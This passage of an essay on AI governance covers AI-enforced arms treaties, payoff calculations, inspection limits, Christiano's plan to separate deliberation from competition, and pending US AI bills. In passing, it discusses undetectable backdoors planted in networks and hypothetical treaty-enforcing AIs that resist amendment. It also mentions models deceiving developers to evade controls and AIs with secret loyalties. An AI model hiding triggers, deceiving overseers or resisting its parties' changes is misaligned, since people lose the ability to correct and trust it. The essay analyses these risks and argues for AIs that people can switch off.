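2. They build AI systems whose goal is to uphold those terms. Both sides can read all the code and training data, so neither has to trust a system that its rival built alone.
3. Each side inspects the shared systems, along with any of the other side's own AIs that the treaty covers.
4. The parties give the shared systems a few specific powers, such as reading sensors in data centres, raising an alarm, and releasing a deposit that a violator has agreed to lose.

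Suppose two countries, A and B, have banned a new weapon, and each is deciding whether to keep the ban or race for the weapon in secret. If both keep it, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1. A country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Now add inspectors who have a 90% chance of catching a secret race early, in which case the other country starts racing too and both score 1. These are A's expected scores:

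| Conditions | A's choice | If B keeps the ban | If B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | Keep | 3 | 0 |
| | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Inspection | Keep | 3 | 0.9 |
| | Race | 1.3 | 1 |
| Inspection and a deposit of 0.5 | Keep | 3 | 0.9 |
| | Race | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Without inspection, A does better by racing whatever B does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection turns it into a stag hunt, in which A prefers to keep the ban if it expects B to do the same, but would still race if it expected B to race. Adding the deposit makes keeping the ban A's best choice whatever B does.

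The inspectors don't have to be very good here, because if they catch a secret race with probability *p*, racing against an honest rival is worth 4 − 3*p*, which is less than 3 once *p* is above a third. But if the winner could dominate the world and valued that at 100 instead of 4, the inspectors would have to catch about 98% of secret races, and few countries could afford a deposit large enough to make much difference. A treaty on advanced AI may therefore be much easier to enforce before anyone is close to a decisive lead.

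False alarms are a problem too. If each of two countries has a 2% chance per year of setting one off by accident, there is about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 years. A treaty that collapsed at the first alarm probably wouldn't last, so the parties would need time for a second inspection before anyone started racing.

### What would inspectors have to see?

Inspectors can enforce some treaties, such as a limit on the size of data centres, by counting chips and measuring electricity use. To enforce treaties that depend on an AI's goals, they would need interpretability (working out what a model is doing from its internal activity) to be far more reliable than it is now.

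Inspectors would have to tell an AI that wants to uphold the treaty from one that is only waiting for a chance to break it. Their methods would have to work even when a skilled developer had tried to hide something, which is harder than finding an accidental flaw. They would also need proof that the model they examined was the one in use, and they would have to check it again whenever it learned something that might change its goals. They would have to do all this without exposing military secrets, or governments would refuse to let inspectors in.

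Inspection may not always detect sabotage in an AI. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved that, under some standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple networks can plant a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection will find, even with full access to the network. Training the shared systems together would make this kind of sabotage harder, since each side could watch the other. But joint training wouldn't help with the AIs each country builds for its own army. Nor would it guarantee that the shared systems had the goals both sides intended, since Lindsey's warning that alignment training often generalises poorly applies here too.

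### When a treaty becomes permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, and barred its other members from getting any. Its initial term was 25 years, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, along with that division of power.

A country can still leave that treaty with three months' notice, but a treaty enforced by AIs might have no exit. If the AIs' goal is to uphold the original terms, they have a reason to resist amendments, and they might treat a proposal to relax the rules as a first step towards cheating. Requiring unanimity would make the treaty even harder to amend. If ten parties each had an independent 80% chance of approving a sensible change, the chance of all ten approving it would be only about 11%.

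It would be safer to give the AIs the goal of upholding whatever terms the parties currently agree on, and to let the parties switch them off through a procedure the AIs don't control. But a treaty strong enough to defeat any challenge for ever would still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if no single person or machine ruled.

### Letting AIs compete while people think

Another approach, suggested by Christiano in 2021, is to decouple deliberation from competition. Deliberation is how people work out what they want, by thinking, learning and talking to one another. Competition includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, whether or not they would endorse them on reflection.

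Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each have an aligned AI that earns money, provides protection and gathers influence, which would give them time to reflect. Once they had made up their minds, they could tell their AIs what to do with that influence. Alternatively, they could pause their competition while they reflected, but they would have to stop economic development as well as fighting, since any growth might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano considers such a pause too ambitious to rely on.

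This plan depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, because it works only if an AI holding resources for an undecided owner can keep up with an AI that already has a goal. The AIs must also be able to protect their owners from whatever the competition produces.

Persuasion is the hardest thing to shield them from. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments to learn from him, but Bob can use the same conversations to manipulate her. They could agree on rules against manipulation, or they could think separately for a long time and meet later, though by then either might have become hostile. Christiano doesn't expect a clean solution. One reader added that an AI in a strange enough conflict might be unable to predict what its owner would want and have to consult them, which would bring the owner back into the competition.

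The outcome of the competition can also affect the deliberation. Suppose Alice and Bob talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed. It may be obvious that Alice has won before she and Bob reach an agreement, and she'll then have much less reason to compromise. Christiano suggests that they agree early on to keep the result hidden from both of them until they have settled their differences, though he admits the idea is rather weird.

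Competition may also benefit people by punishing their mistakes. Christiano imagined a community with terrible habits of reasoning. Normally it would lose out to groups with more accurate beliefs, but under this plan its AIs would protect its wealth however foolish it became. Wei Dai thought the danger could be much greater. He suggested that modern standards of reasoning may have spread largely through conquest and fear of it, and that nobody knows how to maintain them without such pressure.

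Dai guessed that more than half of the future's potential value would be lost to bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might prevent perhaps half of the first kind and few of the second. By his figures, removing competition would lose only about 5% of the future's value through bad thinking, so the plan could easily be worthwhile if unchecked competition would do more damage. By Dai's figure, protecting people from competition without teaching them to think better could be a serious mistake. Neither offers much evidence, and we can't settle the question from history, because no society has ever been rich, safe and free of rivals for long.

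Christiano estimated that delaying the settlement of space would lose only about a billionth of its value per year, or one part in 40 million over 25 years. But that holds only if nobody else sets out in the meantime. He expected strong global coordination before anyone left, so even this plan for living with competition needs an agreement on when settlement can begin.

### Rules for decisions that are hard to undo

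People may have to make such agreements quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They note that at ten times its actual speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

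MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every such problem to an aligned superintelligence. Some problems will arise before it exists, and some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

That opportunity could disappear once one side becomes confident of winning. Suppose the winner of a race gets 99% of some new resource and the loser gets 1%, and each side values its share at the square root of its size, because the first part matters most. At even odds, racing is worth about 0.55 to each side and an equal split is worth 0.71, so both would agree to the split. Once one side is more than about 68% sure of winning, it would rather race than split equally. It might still accept an unequal split, but the likely loser would have much less bargaining power.

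MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, want people to start designing a legal framework for resources in space now. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but its members disagree about who owns what a company mines, and any of them can leave with a year's notice. A new agreement could let people use the Solar System while banning settlement of other stars until most of the world had agreed how to divide them.

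New institutions could also have an expiry date. The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that members can vote to remove the date, but they have to do so openly. A fixed date is also risky in an arms race. If everyone knows that a ban ends in year 20, each side has a reason to prepare in year 19, and its rivals have a reason to prepare even earlier. It would be better for the enforcers' powers to expire while the ban continued, and for the parties to vote on renewing those powers several years before they ran out.

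The third kind of rule would limit the commitments people can make. Christiano was most inclined to restrict some types of binding commitment that AI might make possible, because people could use them to lock in a bad view permanently. He thought totalitarian governments were only a small part of this risk, since citizens of a democracy might bind themselves in the same way.

Such a rule could undermine treaties, which also depend on binding promises. The two are compatible if the law treats promises about actions differently from promises about beliefs. A country that gives up a weapon for 30 years can still decide that this was a mistake, but a man who has an AI remove his ability to doubt his religion can no longer decide that he was wrong to do so. Many legal systems already make a similar distinction. They enforce ordinary employment contracts but won't let anyone sell himself into slavery.

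### What has the US Congress proposed?

The United States has no law like this for advanced AI yet, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Stage in early December 2026 | Main controls | Likely effect on a race |
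|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | House proposal | Independent verifiers but no binding federal safety standards | The government learns more about the race but sets no general speed limit |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Government approval before release | Companies can't rush a model to market without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and liability for harm | The government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

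None of these is law. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so any that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

Representative Jay Obernolte proposed the FRONTIER Act in July with support from both parties. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. A new official would have licensed outside verifiers and received reports of serious incidents. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls among those incidents. Representative Lori Trahan now leads a revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

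Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Requiring approval before release would keep companies from cutting safety checks to launch first. Alone, it would do less to restrain a company that keeps its best model private and uses it to build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act deals with that problem more directly. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, could limit the growth of capabilities or the resources used in development, and could require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,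 adds that violations would carry civil penalties.

The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If technology were advancing ten times faster than usual, that delay would bring 15 years' worth of change.

Two other proposals are narrower. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop later AI models on their own. This wouldn't slow development, but any limit on its speed would need those measurements. On 7 December, California lawmakers proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The White House is moving faster than either legislature on outside safety audits. Its AI task force has given leading developers until 31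 December to hire auditors.

Under a federal speed limit, no American lab would have to slow down alone, because its American rivals would have to slow down too, just as a fine applies to all the fish farmers. The limit would not bind a lab in China. But a law like the SAFE AI Act would still be a useful step towards a treaty, because a government that can't control its own companies can't credibly promise another government that they will slow down.

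### What about someone who refuses every agreement?

A weakness of both treaties and national laws is that somebody can stay outside them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The other members were far stronger, but they weren't willing to fight a war to stop it. A country that refused to limit its AI might be much more dangerous, because AI could help it grow too powerful for anyone to stop. Defenders of a single ruler can argue that only a power above every country could prevent this.

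The best reply is that a few prohibitions may be enough if countries agree on them early. If the members of a pact own 99% of the world's computing power and increase it by 10% a year, while a country outside the pact doubles its 1% every year, the outsider will overtake all of them combined in less than eight years. At the start, though, the members have 99 times as much computing power and may be able to stop the outsider just by refusing to sell it chips.

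The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked partly in this way. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Eventually every country did. The ban was also narrow enough for governments with very different values to accept, because manufacturers had to replace certain chemicals but nobody had to give up refrigerators.

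A similar list for AI might include fully automated AI research without human oversight, AIs with secret loyalties, and unauthorised probes to other stars. Each could help someone escape every later agreement, and a government can forgo them without abandoning its way of life. Banning unauthorised probes would also take fewer resources than any other defence against locust-like settlers, because the ban would apply before they had a head start.

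Narrow bans are still hard to enforce. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through another firm. Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion. MacAskill and Moorhouse want chip production and data centres spread across democratic countries, to make it harder for one group to seize power. That is sensible, but more governments would then have to cooperate to cut off an outsider.

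Better algorithms will gradually weaken any ban that relies on controlling chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only about 400 in five years, and inspectors could easily overlook a building that held them. Treaty members would have to use those years to develop better defences or inspections.

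The reply is also much weaker if the country that refuses is a great power. The rest of the world couldn't cut off the United States or China without enormous losses, and trying to do so by force might cause the kind of catastrophe the ban was supposed to prevent. There is no good substitute for persuading those two countries to sign.

Some value erosion involves no single act that anyone could ban. For example, actors who give up leisure might grow slightly faster than those who don't, without breaking any rule. Independent governments could agree to tax away that advantage, but every one of them would have to keep doing so. If the actors were fast-growing digital minds, the governments might also have very little time to negotiate.
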